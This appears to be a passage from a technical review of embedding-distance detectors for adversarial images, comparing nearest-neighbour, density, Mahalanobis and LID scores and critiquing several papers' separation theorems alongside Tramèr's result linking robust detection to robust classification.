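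Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a source photograph so that its embedding came as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide photograph. The embedding was the 4,096 numbers output by the second-to-last layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. With pixel changes limited to 5/255, the altered image's embedding was on average 32% as far from the guide's as the original source's was. With a limit of 10/255 it was 12% as far, and people still saw only the source.

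The first-order approximation explains how such a move starts but not its full length. When Sabour and colleagues optimised images against a linear approximation of the network around the source, the results were still at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. Real attacks recompute the gradient at every step, so they follow a curved path that a single Jacobian does not describe.

Training isn't the whole cause either, since a CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights gave almost the same results in that layer (34% at 5/255 and 12% at 10/255). One likely reason is that the attacker controls 154,587 pixel channels and has to match only 4,096 numbers.

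### Why the move leads towards another class

The last layer of a classifier gives each class c a score w_c·z + b_c, where z is the embedding, w_c a vector of weights and b_c a constant. The network converts these scores into probabilities p_c. For an image whose true class is y, the usual training error is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the embedding is

Σ p_c (w_c − w_y).

The error rises fastest when the embedding moves away from the weights of the true class and towards those of the most likely wrong classes. Once the network gives "truck" nearly all the probability for the frog image, this direction is close to w_truck − w_frog.

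Su and colleagues study neural collapse, a pattern in which the training embeddings of each class shrink towards their mean when a network is trained for long enough. The class means are all the same distance from the overall centre, and the angles between them, measured from that centre, are as large as possible, which is 96 degrees for ten classes. The weights w_c for each class point along that class's mean, so w_truck − w_frog points from the frog cluster to the truck cluster.

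Neural collapse also narrows the range of clean distances, which is wide for photographs in pixel space. Two training images are either almost at the same point or separated by 1.49 times the common length of the class means. But other researchers found that embeddings of test images do not collapse in this way, and Su and colleagues confirmed it. A detector receives new images, so its range of clean distances is wider than the range for training images.

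Su and colleagues attacked two networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the attacked embeddings by predicted class. These averages pointed in nearly the same directions as the clean class means but had very different lengths, which they call "cluster leaping". The gradient formula suggests an explanation, because nothing in it stops the attack when the embedding reaches the new class's mean, and extra steps push the embedding past it. If the embedding overshoots by half the distance between the old and new class means, it is 1.63 times as far from the centre as the new mean, but its direction differs by only 18 degrees.

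The displacement builds up through the layers. Sabour and colleagues used an attack that aimed only to change the label, then compared which units were active for the original and altered images. Of the units active for either image, 94% were active for both in the first layer but only 39% in the 4,096-number layer. In the networks of Su and colleagues, an attack reduced accuracy to zero, but assigning each attacked image to the class with the nearest mean in an early layer still gave the right class about 40% of the time.

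### Between clusters, inside the wrong one, or past it

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared average distances in the last convolutional layer. Many attacked images lay farther from their original class than its ordinary members do, and the great majority had moved much closer to the target class. An image can move closer to the target class and still be farther from it than real members are, and a distance detector depends on that remaining difference.

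The number of attack steps affects where an adversarial image's embedding lies. Ma and colleagues used two versions of an iterative attack, one that stops as soon as the classifier errs and one that always runs for 50 steps. The 50-step version goes well beyond the decision boundary. Earlier researchers had switched off half of a network's units at random and measured how much its predictions varied. Only 4% of the 50-step examples had more variable predictions than normal images, compared with at least 74.7% of examples from other attacks.

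Yet on CIFAR-10, a density-based detector found the 50-step attack far more easily than the version that stops early, with an AUC of 99% against 68%. This is probably because the region that the network labels "truck" is much larger than the cluster of real trucks. The network can classify an embedding deep in that region as a truck with high confidence even when it is far from every truck in the reference set.

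The feature attack of Sabour and colleagues leaves much less to detect, because it tries to match the embedding of a real image, called the guide. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours, not counting the guide itself, and in 95 they shared at least two. The altered embeddings also fitted a Gaussian model of the embeddings around the guide's well. Embeddings from an attack that aimed only to change the label did not fit such a model of their own nearest neighbours.

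The attack still leaves one sign of tampering, because the altered embedding is much closer to the guide than real images of that class are to their nearest neighbours. A detector could flag such a small distance, but only if its reference set contains the guide, and most detectors look for large distances. The attack sometimes failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the allowed perturbation was large enough for traces of the guide to show.

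### Four ways to score an embedding

Let r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k be the distances from an embedding z to its k nearest reference embeddings z_j. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use four scores common in this field:

- Mean nearest-neighbour distance: (1/k)·Σ rⱼ
- Kernel density: (1/n)·Σ K(z − z_j), summed over all n references
- Mahalanobis distance: √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean embeddings
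- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID): −1 / [(1/k)·Σ log(rⱼ/r_k)]

A small model with ten classes in a 512-dimensional embedding shows how they differ. The class means are arranged as in neural collapse, each at distance 1 from the centre. Members of a class scatter equally in all directions and are typically 0.40 apart. The reference set has ten images per class. The mean distance uses k = 10, LID uses k = 20, and the kernel is exp(−r²/2h²) with a bandwidth h of 0.26, the value Ma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10. The typical values in the table are calculated from the formulas.

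| Position of the embedding | Mean distance | Density | Mahalanobis | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its own cluster (clean) | 0.40 | 0.031 | 22.6 | 1.5 |
| 60% of the way to the wrong cluster | 0.72 | 0.002 | 22.5 | 6.4 |
| Inside the wrong cluster | 0.40 | 0.031 | 22.6 | 1.5 |
| Past the wrong cluster by half the gap | 0.85 | 0.0005 | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| Inside the wrong cluster, plus 0.3 in rarely used directions | 0.50 | 0.016 | 33.0 | 1.7 |

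None of the scores change when the embedding lands well inside the wrong cluster. Real clean images would also vary around the first row, which would often hide small differences between rows.

The mean distance to the k nearest neighbours rises when an input moves into an emptier region, whatever the direction, so it does not distinguish an attack from an unusual photograph that is far from everything. It also depends on k. With k = 20 in this model, half of a clean image's neighbours come from other classes, and the mean distance is 0.97. It falls to 0.85 for the embedding 60% of the way across, so the attack makes the input look more normal.

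Kernel density also measures how empty the surroundings are, but gives most of its weight to the closest references. At a bandwidth of 0.26, a reference at distance 1.0 counts about 1/260 as much as one at 0.5. Ma and colleagues' best bandwidths ranged from 0.26 for CIFAR-10 to 3.79 for MNIST. If the bandwidth is too small, nearly every input has a density close to zero, and if it is too large, the density depends mainly on the distance to the centre of the data.

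The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the clean data's standard deviation in that direction. Suppose clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A point one standard deviation from the centre along each axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.4. Moving it 0.5 farther out along the second axis raises that distance to 6.1, but raises its Euclidean distance from the centre by only 0.2%.

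This rescaling also restores distance concentration. If the clean data are Gaussian with D coordinates, every rescaled direction has the same variance, so the effective dimension is D however correlated the original coordinates were. For D = 512, the relative spread of the distance to the centre is 3%, compared with 16% for an effective dimension of 20. But a shift of five standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25 to the squared distance, which has a standard deviation of 32 on clean data, so an attack must disturb several directions in which clean data vary little to stand out. The defender also needs far more clean images than coordinates to estimate the smallest variances reliably.

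The Mahalanobis distance from a single mean for all classes misses an embedding between two clusters, because that position is closer to the overall centre than the clusters are. Measuring from the mean of the predicted class, using the covariance within classes, would detect it. An embedding that reached the wrong cluster would still look normal.

### What local intrinsic dimensionality measures

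LID depends only on the ratios between distances. Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms of these distances divided by the largest are −0.69, −0.36, −0.11 and 0, which average −0.29. LID is the negative reciprocal of this average, or about 3.5. For neighbours at 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the average is −0.044 and LID is about 23. Multiplying all the distances by ten changes neither result. LID therefore measures how tightly the distances from a point to its neighbours cluster, which makes it a local version of distance concentration.

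Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how fast the share of the data around a point grows with distance. If F(r) is the share within distance r of the point, LID at that distance is r·F′(r)/F(r), and LID at the point is the limit as r shrinks to zero. For data spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, LID equals m, which is why it is called a dimensionality.

LID rises when an embedding moves at right angles to its neighbours, because the move makes its distances to them more alike. For example, a move of length 1 changes distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 to 1.12, 1.22, 1.35 and 1.41, which raises LID from 3.5 to 9.3. Increasing all the distances by the same factor does not change LID.

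In 2018, Ma and colleagues argued for using LID rather than density. They reasoned that a clean image lies near a low-dimensional surface and has neighbours on that surface. An attack can change every coordinate, so it probably pushes the image off the surface. The altered image's neighbours then come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions. Ma and colleagues' example with equal mean distances, described earlier, showed that LID can differ even when density is the same.

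Their own measurements fit only part of this argument. Random noise also pushes an image off the surface, yet noisy images had almost the same LID as clean ones at the final layer. On a CIFAR-10 network with 26 processing stages, attacked images became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the end. If leaving the surface were enough to raise LID, noisy images should also have a higher LID than clean ones, and attacked images should be distinguishable in early layers.

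Their setup suggests a simpler explanation. Ma and colleagues used 20 neighbours from random batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, which contain about ten images of each class. A clean image in a well-clustered embedding therefore has roughly ten close neighbours from its own class and ten distant ones from others, which gives a low LID. An image embedded between two clusters is about equally far from the members of both, which gives a high LID. In the model above, which has this structure, LID rises from 1.5 to 6.4 although the dimension of the data stays the same. If this explanation is right, LID detects attacks whose embeddings fall between clusters but misses those whose embeddings fall inside one.

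Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, repeated the analysis on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the attacks' confidence, which controls how far an attack goes past the decision boundary, and also tested attacks made on a different network. They reported limitations in both settings and found LID ineffective for attacks made on the other network. That result is awkward to explain if adversarial examples inherently occupy high-dimensional regions, but makes more sense if LID depends on the path an attack takes through one particular network.

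The earlier finding that attackers can reorder neighbours more easily when LID is high comes with a formula. Furon (2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval*, asked how far a stored embedding must move towards a query to climb from rank k_x to rank k_t among its neighbours. As a share of the original distance, the answer is typically about

1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/LID),

which for large LID is close to log(k_x/k_t)/LID. To climb from 100th to 10th, the embedding must cover 37% of the distance if LID is 5, but only 7% if LID is 30. In ResNet-50 embeddings of CIFAR and ImageNet, Furon often found values above 30. The feature attacks on CaffeNet covered 88% of the distance to their guides, so attackers can move embeddings much farther than reordering requires.

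According to an earlier theorem by other researchers, any move slightly longer than the distance given by this formula was certain to succeed. Furon derived the full distribution of the required distance and showed that success is only probable. In the example above, a move of exactly that distance works a little less than half the time.

High values of LID are also the hardest to estimate. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022) point out in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* that the variance of the estimate grows with the square of LID. With 20 neighbours, the estimate for a true LID of 23 has a standard error of about 5. Clean images with a high LID are therefore easy to confuse with attacked ones.

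MultiLID, a variant of LID by Lorenz and colleagues, keeps the k values −log(rⱼ/r_k) as a list instead of averaging them. Averaging can give different sets of distances the same LID. Neighbours at distances of 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 and 1.0 have an LID of 3.5, and so do neighbours at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, although the first set has no especially close neighbour. On CIFAR-10, they found that the values for the nearest few neighbours were higher for clean images than for images altered by a one-step attack. This means that a clean image tends to have a few neighbours that are much closer than the rest.

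They also replaced the usual linear classifier with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick out irregular patterns in the list. This makes the detector depend more on examples, because the forest has to learn from attacked images what each kind of attack looks like. A threshold on LID relies instead on the assumption that attacks raise LID.

### Uneven embeddings in vision-language models

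Neural collapse arises when a network learns to sort images into fixed classes. Vision-language models such as CLIP instead learn to place images near matching captions, and their embeddings are distributed differently. Earlier studies found that CLIP's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, with images and texts on separate ellipsoidal shells. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured this unevenness, or anisotropy, in several models and compared them with ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

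Two of their measures use the function P(v) = Σ exp(v·zᵢ), where v is a direction of length 1 and the sum runs over the embeddings. If the embeddings are spread evenly across all directions, P is the same for every v. The researchers computed P along the principal axes. I₁ is the smallest of these values divided by the largest, and I₂ is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A perfectly even spread gives an I₁ of 1 and an I₂ of 0. ALBEF, a model that merges image and text embeddings, had a lower I₁ and a higher I₂ than ResNet-50, as did the other vision-language models.

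Unless the embeddings are centred first, I₁ and I₂ also reflect how far the whole cloud lies from zero, even though moving the cloud changes no distance between its points. For example, a small, perfectly round cloud centred 5 units from zero has an I₁ of about 0.007.

The third measure, the effective rank, measures how evenly the singular values σᵢ of the embedding matrix are distributed. After each σᵢ is divided by their sum, the effective rank equals exp(−Σ σᵢ log σᵢ)/log D, where D is the length of the embedding. All the vision-language models scored lower than ResNet-50, but part of the gap could come from embedding length alone, because the highest possible score is D/log D. That maximum is 269 for 2,048 numbers, the usual length for ResNet-50, and 82 for 512, a common length for CLIP.

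Experiments on a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder show more directly where attacks push these embeddings. The embeddings of attacked ImageNet photographs had more of their squared length in the directions that clean images use least. Reconstructing the embeddings from the ten main axes of the clean data also left larger errors for attacked images than for clean ones. Both results favour the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies such deviations.

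However, the distributions of clean and attacked embeddings differed most along the first 20 principal axes, where clean embeddings vary most. The attack therefore seems to change embeddings along both common and rare directions, and ordinary Euclidean distance may reflect the changes along the common ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues interpret the results as showing that attacks move embeddings off the surface on which clean ones lie, and they base a theorem about expected distances on that idea.

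### When clean and attacked embeddings overlap

Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for ordinary classifiers. They trained a network on MNIST to place each digit near a fixed centre, then attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. The embeddings of the attacked images formed their own clusters near the centres of the wrong classes, overlapping the clusters of real digits. They found the same overlap in a standard classifier and in three networks with existing detectors, one of them based on LID.

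Joe and colleagues conclude that no detector can rely on the distance to a class centre while such overlap persists. That follows for this score, but the evidence doesn't extend to all distance scores. In the main experiment, the attack directly targeted this score by minimising the distance to the wrong class centre. They also judged the overlap from two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which preserve neighbourhoods better than distances. Two groups that overlap on such a map could still differ in rarely used directions or in an earlier layer.

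Differences in what the attacks target probably explain much of the disagreement with the vision-language results. The attacks on CLIP and ALBEF push an embedding away from its original position without a specific target, so it often ends up in an empty region. An attack that targets a real class or image places the embedding among clean ones. Networks trained to form tight clusters may make this easier by providing clear targets, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the network from that of the attack.

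Joe and colleagues proposed to remove the overlap through training. Their network has a fixed centre for each class and another at zero for adversarial examples. In each training round, they attack the current network. Attacks that reach the wrong class's accepted region are labelled "adversarial", and those that fail keep their original label. The network then learns to move every embedding closer to the centre for its label. In use, it assigns an input to the nearest class centre and rejects it if the distance exceeds a threshold set to reject 1% of that class's clean images.

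This gives up one advantage of detection, that the defender can leave the classifier unchanged. It also makes the clean range partly a product of training. The defender uses the attacks available at the time to train the network to create a gap, rather than looking for one that the embedding already contains.

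## Do any theorems guarantee that the two kinds of neighbourhood separate?

No theorem so far guarantees that the two kinds of neighbourhood separate. Two papers from 2026 try to prove that an attack must disturb an input's neighbourhood or its distances, but neither paper's conclusion follows from its premises. An older theorem shows that a plane can cut off almost any single point from a huge random sample, but this does not give a detector. Another result suggests why a guarantee is hard to get. A detector that handled every attack up to a given size would also yield a classifier robust to attacks up to half that size.

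### Rounding pixels to primes

Kaul and colleagues compare an image's neighbourhood in two spaces. The first is the embedding space, where an attack can move the image a long way. They build the second by rounding every channel of every pixel to a prime number, which is meant to make the image move much less under attack.

With a precision of two digits, the method multiplies a channel value of 0.38 by 100 to get 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for each channel determines whether the method rounds down or up, so the value becomes 0.37 or 0.41. Brightening the channel to 0.385 doesn't change the result, because the method drops the fraction from 38.5 before rounding. Darkening it from 0.38 by the full budget of 8/255 gives 0.349, which becomes 34 and then 31 or 37, so the result falls by 0.06 if the method rounds down or 0.04 if it rounds up.

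At higher precision, rounding to primes removes almost no differences between images. With four digits, the 256 levels of an ordinary image file lie 39 or 40 apart, while no gap between consecutive primes below 10,000 exceeds 36. Two levels therefore never round to the same prime, and each channel moves by at most 0.0036. A whole CIFAR-10 image moves a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2, so the prime-rounded space is almost the same as pixel space. Rounding this fine cannot scatter images almost uniformly, which is how Kaul and colleagues describe the rounded images.

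The comparison is still reasonable, since attacks at the usual budget change pixel distances little and embeddings a lot. The argument that the two spaces must disagree is weaker. If the perturbation is small enough for the rounding to absorb, only the embedding changes. If it is larger, both representations change, and Kaul and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods diverge in this case too. This doesn't follow, because both representations can change without their neighbourhoods diverging.

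### Comparing distances across two spaces

The two spaces have different coordinates, so we cannot measure the distance between a point in one and a point in the other. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance instead compares the distances within each space. To compute it, we pair the points of the two sets, allowing fractional pairings, so that distances in one set match the corresponding distances in the other as closely as possible. The squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the average squared mismatch under this pairing.

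Suppose each set has two points, 1 apart in the first space and 3 apart in the second. The best pairing matches the points one to one. Half of all ordered pairs pair a point with itself and contribute nothing. The other half have a mismatch of 2, so the squared distance is ½ × 2² = 2. If the points were 3 apart in both sets, the distance would be zero, however different the spaces were.

In the theorems, each image has a class label. The distance between two images is the larger of their Euclidean distance and a label term, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The strategy is to show that the embedding neighbourhood and the prime-rounded neighbourhood match fairly well for a clean image and badly for an attacked one.

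### The bound on clean neighbourhoods

The first step limits the diameter of a clean neighbourhood, the largest distance between any two of its K members. With probability at least 1 − δ,

diameter ≤ 2μ + 2(√(2 log K / d) + √(2 log(2/δ) / d)),

where μ is the median distance between clean images and d is the length of the embedding. For K = 8, d = 512 and δ = 5%, the second part comes to 0.42.

The proof requires distances between clean embeddings to concentrate around μ, with deviations of order 1/√d. Kaul and colleagues argue that each embedding coordinate has thin tails, citing normalisation and regularisation during training, and then apply the theorem on the length of random vectors described earlier. That theorem also requires the coordinates to be independent. Their argument addresses only the tails, and the coordinates in a trained network depend on one another.

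A more basic conflict is that the same paper describes clean embeddings as clustering by class. If they do, distances do not concentrate around one value. In the ten-class model used above to compare scores, a tenth of all pairs are about 0.40 apart and the rest about 1.54, and increasing the dimension does not merge the two groups.

A similar bound holds without any of these assumptions. If K is less than half the number of reference images, the K nearest all lie within the median distance from the query to the reference images, so no two of them can be more than twice that distance apart. This is true in any number of dimensions, so it is uninformative. In the ten-class model, the published bound is 2 × 1.54 + 0.42 = 3.5, while the eight nearest neighbours of a clean image are about 0.4 apart.

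The looseness of the bound matters because adversarial neighbourhoods also consist of clean reference images. If no distance between clean images is much greater than μ, no set of them can have a diameter near 2μ, so every adversarial neighbourhood also satisfies the clean bound.

### An attack that leaves the neighbours in place

For attacked images, Kaul and colleagues prove a similar bound with two extra terms. One grows with the perturbation budget ε, and the other adds 2 if the predicted label changes. They present these terms as an expansion of the neighbourhood, but both bounds are only upper limits, so the diameter under attack could be the same as without an attack, or even smaller.

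The proof also relies on an assumption about the gap between neighbours. Let D_K be the distance from the clean image to its K-th nearest neighbour. The assumption is that

D_(K+1) − D_K > 2 × (distance the attack moves the query).

When the query moves, its distance to any reference image changes by at most the distance moved. With a gap this wide, the (K+1)-th neighbour therefore cannot become closer than the K-th, and the attacked image keeps the same K neighbours. This step is explicit in the proof. The diameter of a set depends only on its members, so under the theorem's assumption the clean and adversarial diameters are equal, and diameter cannot reveal the attack.

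Concentration makes such gaps very rare. For static images of CIFAR-10 size with 50,000 references, the distances to the eighth and ninth nearest neighbours differ by about 0.007 on average. A full-budget perturbation of length 1.74 would need a gap of 3.5, about 500 times as large.

Clusters can produce a wide gap, but still not one that covers a successful attack. In the ten-class model with ten references per class, the best choice is K = 10, where the next neighbour belongs to another class and the gap is 1.14. The assumption then allows moves of up to 0.57, whereas an embedding has to travel about 0.75 to reach the midpoint between two class means. The label term makes matters worse. In this theorem the attacked image carries its predicted label, so a change of label counts as a move of at least 1, and the gap has to exceed 2. (Another definition in the same paper gives the attacked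 image its true label, which would remove this term.)

For the prime-rounded space, the corresponding theorem assumes that the neighbours stay the same. Its clean bound also uses the gap between primes without dividing it by 10,000. For CIFAR-10 with four digits and K = 8, this adds about 19,000 to the permitted diameter, although no two images in the unit cube are more than 55.4 apart.

### When is the margin above zero?

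A separation needs a lower limit for attacked images that exceeds an upper limit for clean ones. Kaul and colleagues do derive a lower limit, and the inequality itself is correct. They divide the attacked image's K neighbours into an inner and an outer group by their distance from the query. Let γ be the gap between the farthest inner neighbour and the nearest outer one, θ the share of neighbours in the outer group, and D the diameter of the prime-rounded neighbourhood. If γ exceeds D, then

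squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance ≥ 2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D)².

This is because an inner and an outer neighbour must be at least γ apart in the embedding, while any two points of the other neighbourhood are at most D apart. If γ is smaller than D, the limit is zero.

For clean images the squared distance is at most 4(1 − 1/K)(U₁ + U₂)², where U₁ and U₂ are upper limits on the radius of the neighbourhood in the two spaces. With K = 8 and the most favourable split, θ = ½, the adversarial limit exceeds the clean one only if

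γ > D + 2.6(U₁ + U₂).

γ can't be larger than the distance between an inner and an outer neighbour, both of which are clean images. U₁, as they derive it, is slightly more than the median distance between clean images. A positive margin therefore requires two of a query's nearest neighbours, both clean images, to be more than 2.6 times the median distance apart. In the ten-class model that distance would be over 4, but almost no pair is more than about 1.6 apart. The clean bound therefore assumes a concentration of distances that practically rules out the margin the final theorem needs.

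The lower limit is probably zero in their own illustration too, unless the illustration uses rescaled distances. The gap γ there is 3.567, but CIFAR-10 images are on average about 9.9 from their nearest neighbour in pixel space, so it would be unusual for eight neighbours in the prime-rounded space to lie within 3.567 of one another.

The final theorem avoids contradiction by defining the margin as the largest of three numbers: the margin just described, the reverse margin, in which the clean discrepancy is larger, and zero. The reverse margin is positive only if the attack shrinks the embedding neighbourhood's radius to less than 38% of its clean value, whereas the paper describes an expansion. When neither margin is positive, the theorem guarantees no separation. A further lemma correctly shows that a threshold makes few errors if the margin is positive and the estimates are accurate enough,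 but it does not prove that the margin is positive. The limits also depend on the image, so even positive margins would not guarantee one threshold that works for every input.

Kaul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the margin grows in proportion to dσ²ε², where σ is a constant describing the network's sensitivity, so it would increase with both the dimension and the strength of the attack. But they assume only that the embedding's average squared movement is at most dσ²ε², and they treat this upper bound as the actual size of the movement. An embedding that did not move at all would also satisfy the bound, and the attack would then be undetectable from it.

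Even a large movement of an embedding does not always open a gap between its inner and outer neighbours. In the earlier LID example, where an embedding moves at right angles to its four neighbours, the gap between the nearer two and the farther two falls from 0.20 to about 0.12. A remark in the appendix gives the gap that can be certified from clean geometry. This gap shrinks as the budget grows, and by a further 2 whenever the label changes.

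The authors acknowledge some of these restrictions. They describe the guarantees as local results that depend on the assumed sensitivity and on regular neighbourhoods, and they expect weak signals from changes such as blurring, which distort both spaces in similar ways. The proofs cover only nearest neighbours, but three of the detector's six measurements use a small set of cluster centres. The detector also computes distances separately for positions and labels, whereas the theorems combine them. The theorems therefore do not explain the detector's high test scores.

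### Leaving the surface without moving farther away

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that attacks raise an embedding's expected distance to clean embeddings. They assume that clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others and lie within a distance α of a surface, and that an attack pushes the embedding to a distance of at least γ from that surface, where γ > 3α. They also assume that clean and attacked embeddings each follow a Gaussian distribution.

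To connect the attack with the surface, they describe an attacker who makes the embedding as unusual as possible, by maximising its squared Mahalanobis distance from the original. Their solution for the attacked embedding is

z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z,

where z is the original embedding, Σ the covariance matrix of clean embeddings, I the identity matrix and λ a positive number. Along an axis with variance s, this multiplies the coordinate by λ/(s + λ), which is always less than 1. Every coordinate shrinks, and those along the high-variance axes shrink most.

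If the clean embeddings are centred on zero, the formula moves the attacked embedding closer to them, which contradicts the theorem built on the formula. For example, with variances of 100 and 1 on two axes and λ = 10, the point (10, 1) becomes (0.91, 0.91), and its root-mean-square distance to a random clean point falls from 14.2 to 10.1. The same happens with any variances. For a centred Gaussian, the expected distance is convex in each coordinate and symmetric about zero, so shrinking a coordinate can only reduce it.

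It also conflicts with the claim that attacks amplify the directions pointing away from the surface. If the surface is flat, passes through zero and is spanned by the high-variance axes, the formula shrinks the remaining coordinates too, which moves the embedding towards the surface.

The formula minimises the squared Mahalanobis distance between the original and attacked embeddings plus a penalty on the length of z′, so it does not give the attack that maximises that distance. Its shrinkage towards zero could increase distances for CLIP embeddings, which lie in a cone away from zero, but the Mahalanobis distance between the two embeddings does not depend on where zero is, so the attack that maximises it should not either. For a move of fixed length, the Mahalanobis distance is largest when the move is entirely along the axis with the smallest variance. This corrected answer fits the CLIP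 measurements described earlier, in which attacked embeddings had more of their squared length in rarely used directions. Such a move would also usually raise the expected squared distance by about the squared length of the move.

A separate problem is that the theorem's condition, γ > 3α, concerns distances from a surface rather than distances between embeddings. It ensures that the attacked embedding is more than 2α from every clean one, but clean embeddings can be much farther apart than that, since α measures the surface's thickness and not its width. For example, Gaussian embeddings with 512 coordinates and nearly equal variances of about 1 lie close to a shell of radius 22.6, with 99.9% of them within 2.4 of it. The formula produces points near the centre of this shell when λ is small, and the centre is 22.6 from the shell, far more than the required 3 × 2.4. Yet the centre is closer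 to a typical clean embedding (about 22.6) than two clean embeddings are to each other (about 32).

On a flat surface, an attack that moved the embedding only at right angles to the surface would raise the expected distance, but under the premises the increase can be tiny. Suppose clean embeddings are typically 10 apart, α is 0.1, and the attack ends just over 0.3 from the surface. The root-mean-square distance to the clean embeddings then rises by as little as 0.004. With an effective dimension of 20, this score has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across clean inputs, so the AUC could be barely above 50%.

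### A plane for every point

*Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) proves one guarantee of separation in high dimensions. For example, if 2.7 million points are drawn independently and uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions, then with probability above 99%, every point can be separated from all the others by a hyperplane.

The proof separates a point x from the others with a plane at right angles to the line from the centre to x, at a distance r from the centre. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so x almost certainly lies beyond the plane. Another random point lies almost at right angles to x as seen from the centre, and its chance of falling beyond the plane is at most ½(1 − r²)^(n/2). Adding up the chances of failure over all points and pairs gives the theorem, which allows the number of points to grow exponentially with the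 dimension n.

They prove a similar result for the unit cube when the coordinates are independent. For static images of CIFAR-10 size, their formula covers only 143 points at 99% confidence, but they note that it is far from optimal. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound, directly gives a much stronger result. If the plane passes through a typical static image, another static image falls beyond it with probability at most e^(−512), or about one in 10²²², so no collection of static images that could ever exist would be likely to contain one beyond the plane.

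Gorban and Tyukin propose using this to repair an AI system that has made a known mistake. An engineer can add one linear rule that detects the input that caused the mistake, without retraining the system or changing its behaviour on the other examples. Such a rule can block an adversarial image that has already been identified.

Detection requires a rule that exists before the attack arrives. The theorem provides a plane for each point only after the point is known, and it does so as readily for clean points as for attacked ones, so being separable from the reference set does not indicate an attack. Each plane is also so specific that it misses an attacked version of any other static image, which falls on the same side as the clean images.

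The theorem does not guarantee that a plane can separate an adversarial example from its original, because it assumes independent points and an adversarial example is a close copy. With random sign noise at the full budget of 8/255, the altered static image lies 16.1 from the centre. Its original reaches 15.9 in the same direction, so a plane that separates the two has to fit into a gap of 0.19. A plane placed halfway to the centre would reject both images.

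A single plane may fail to separate two whole populations, even in very high dimension. For example, random sign noise brightens and darkens each channel equally often, so clean and noisy static have the same centre and are symmetric about it. Any plane's score therefore has an AUC of exactly 50%. A real attack may have a preferred direction that a plane can detect, but that depends on the attack, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

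Even the result for single points is weaker for photographs, because their effective dimension r is lower than that of static. For a typical point in Gaussian data, the plane through it lies √r standard deviations from the centre of the other points' projections. That distance is 55 standard deviations for static of CIFAR-10 size but only 4.5 for r = 20. If an image has low contrast and lies half as far from the centre as usual, the distance drops to 2.2, and about 630 of 50,000 other images fall beyond the plane. Rescaling the data by their covariance, which Gorban and Tyukin also discuss, gives all directions equal variance and restores much of the effect.

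### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust at budget ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at ε/2, on at least as large a share of images. A detector is robust on an image x at budget ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input.

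Given an input, the classifier runs the detector and, if the detector accepts, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the original for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If there is none, it guesses.

If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, the search is sure to find an accepted input, because x itself is within the search area and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input, but any input within ε/2 of the attacked image is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. The detector correctly labels every input it accepts within ε of x, so whatever the search finds has the correct label. In the theory of error-correcting codes, the same reasoning shows that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

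The classifier is impractical because of its search. For a detector with a budget of 8/255, the search has to cover every image within 4/255, and on CIFAR-10 the count of such images is a 2,932-digit number. Gradient methods can search faster, but for a neural network they aren't guaranteed to find an accepted input. The construction doesn't need extra training data, however, because it uses the finished detector unchanged.

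Robust classification is surely possible in principle, since people manage it. Tramèr argues that current classifiers are held back mostly by a shortage of data rather than of computing power, and nobody knows how to make a classifier robust by running a slow search on each input. A detector that implied a classifier far better than the best existing ones would therefore be a major and unexpected advance. Tramèr calls this evidence rather than proof, since slow classifiers might turn out to be more robust than anyone expects.

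This argument can be used to check published detectors. Adding a detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate gives a cautious upper limit on the total failure rate. Subtracting that limit from 100% gives the robust accuracy that the detector implies at half the budget. An AUC alone is not enough for this calculation. The table shows the results for four CIFAR-10 or MNIST detectors, including two discussed earlier.

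| Detector's signal | Data | Claimed budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | 4.2, Euclidean | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and model uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, Euclidean | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per channel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Response to added noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per channel | at least 66% | 79% |

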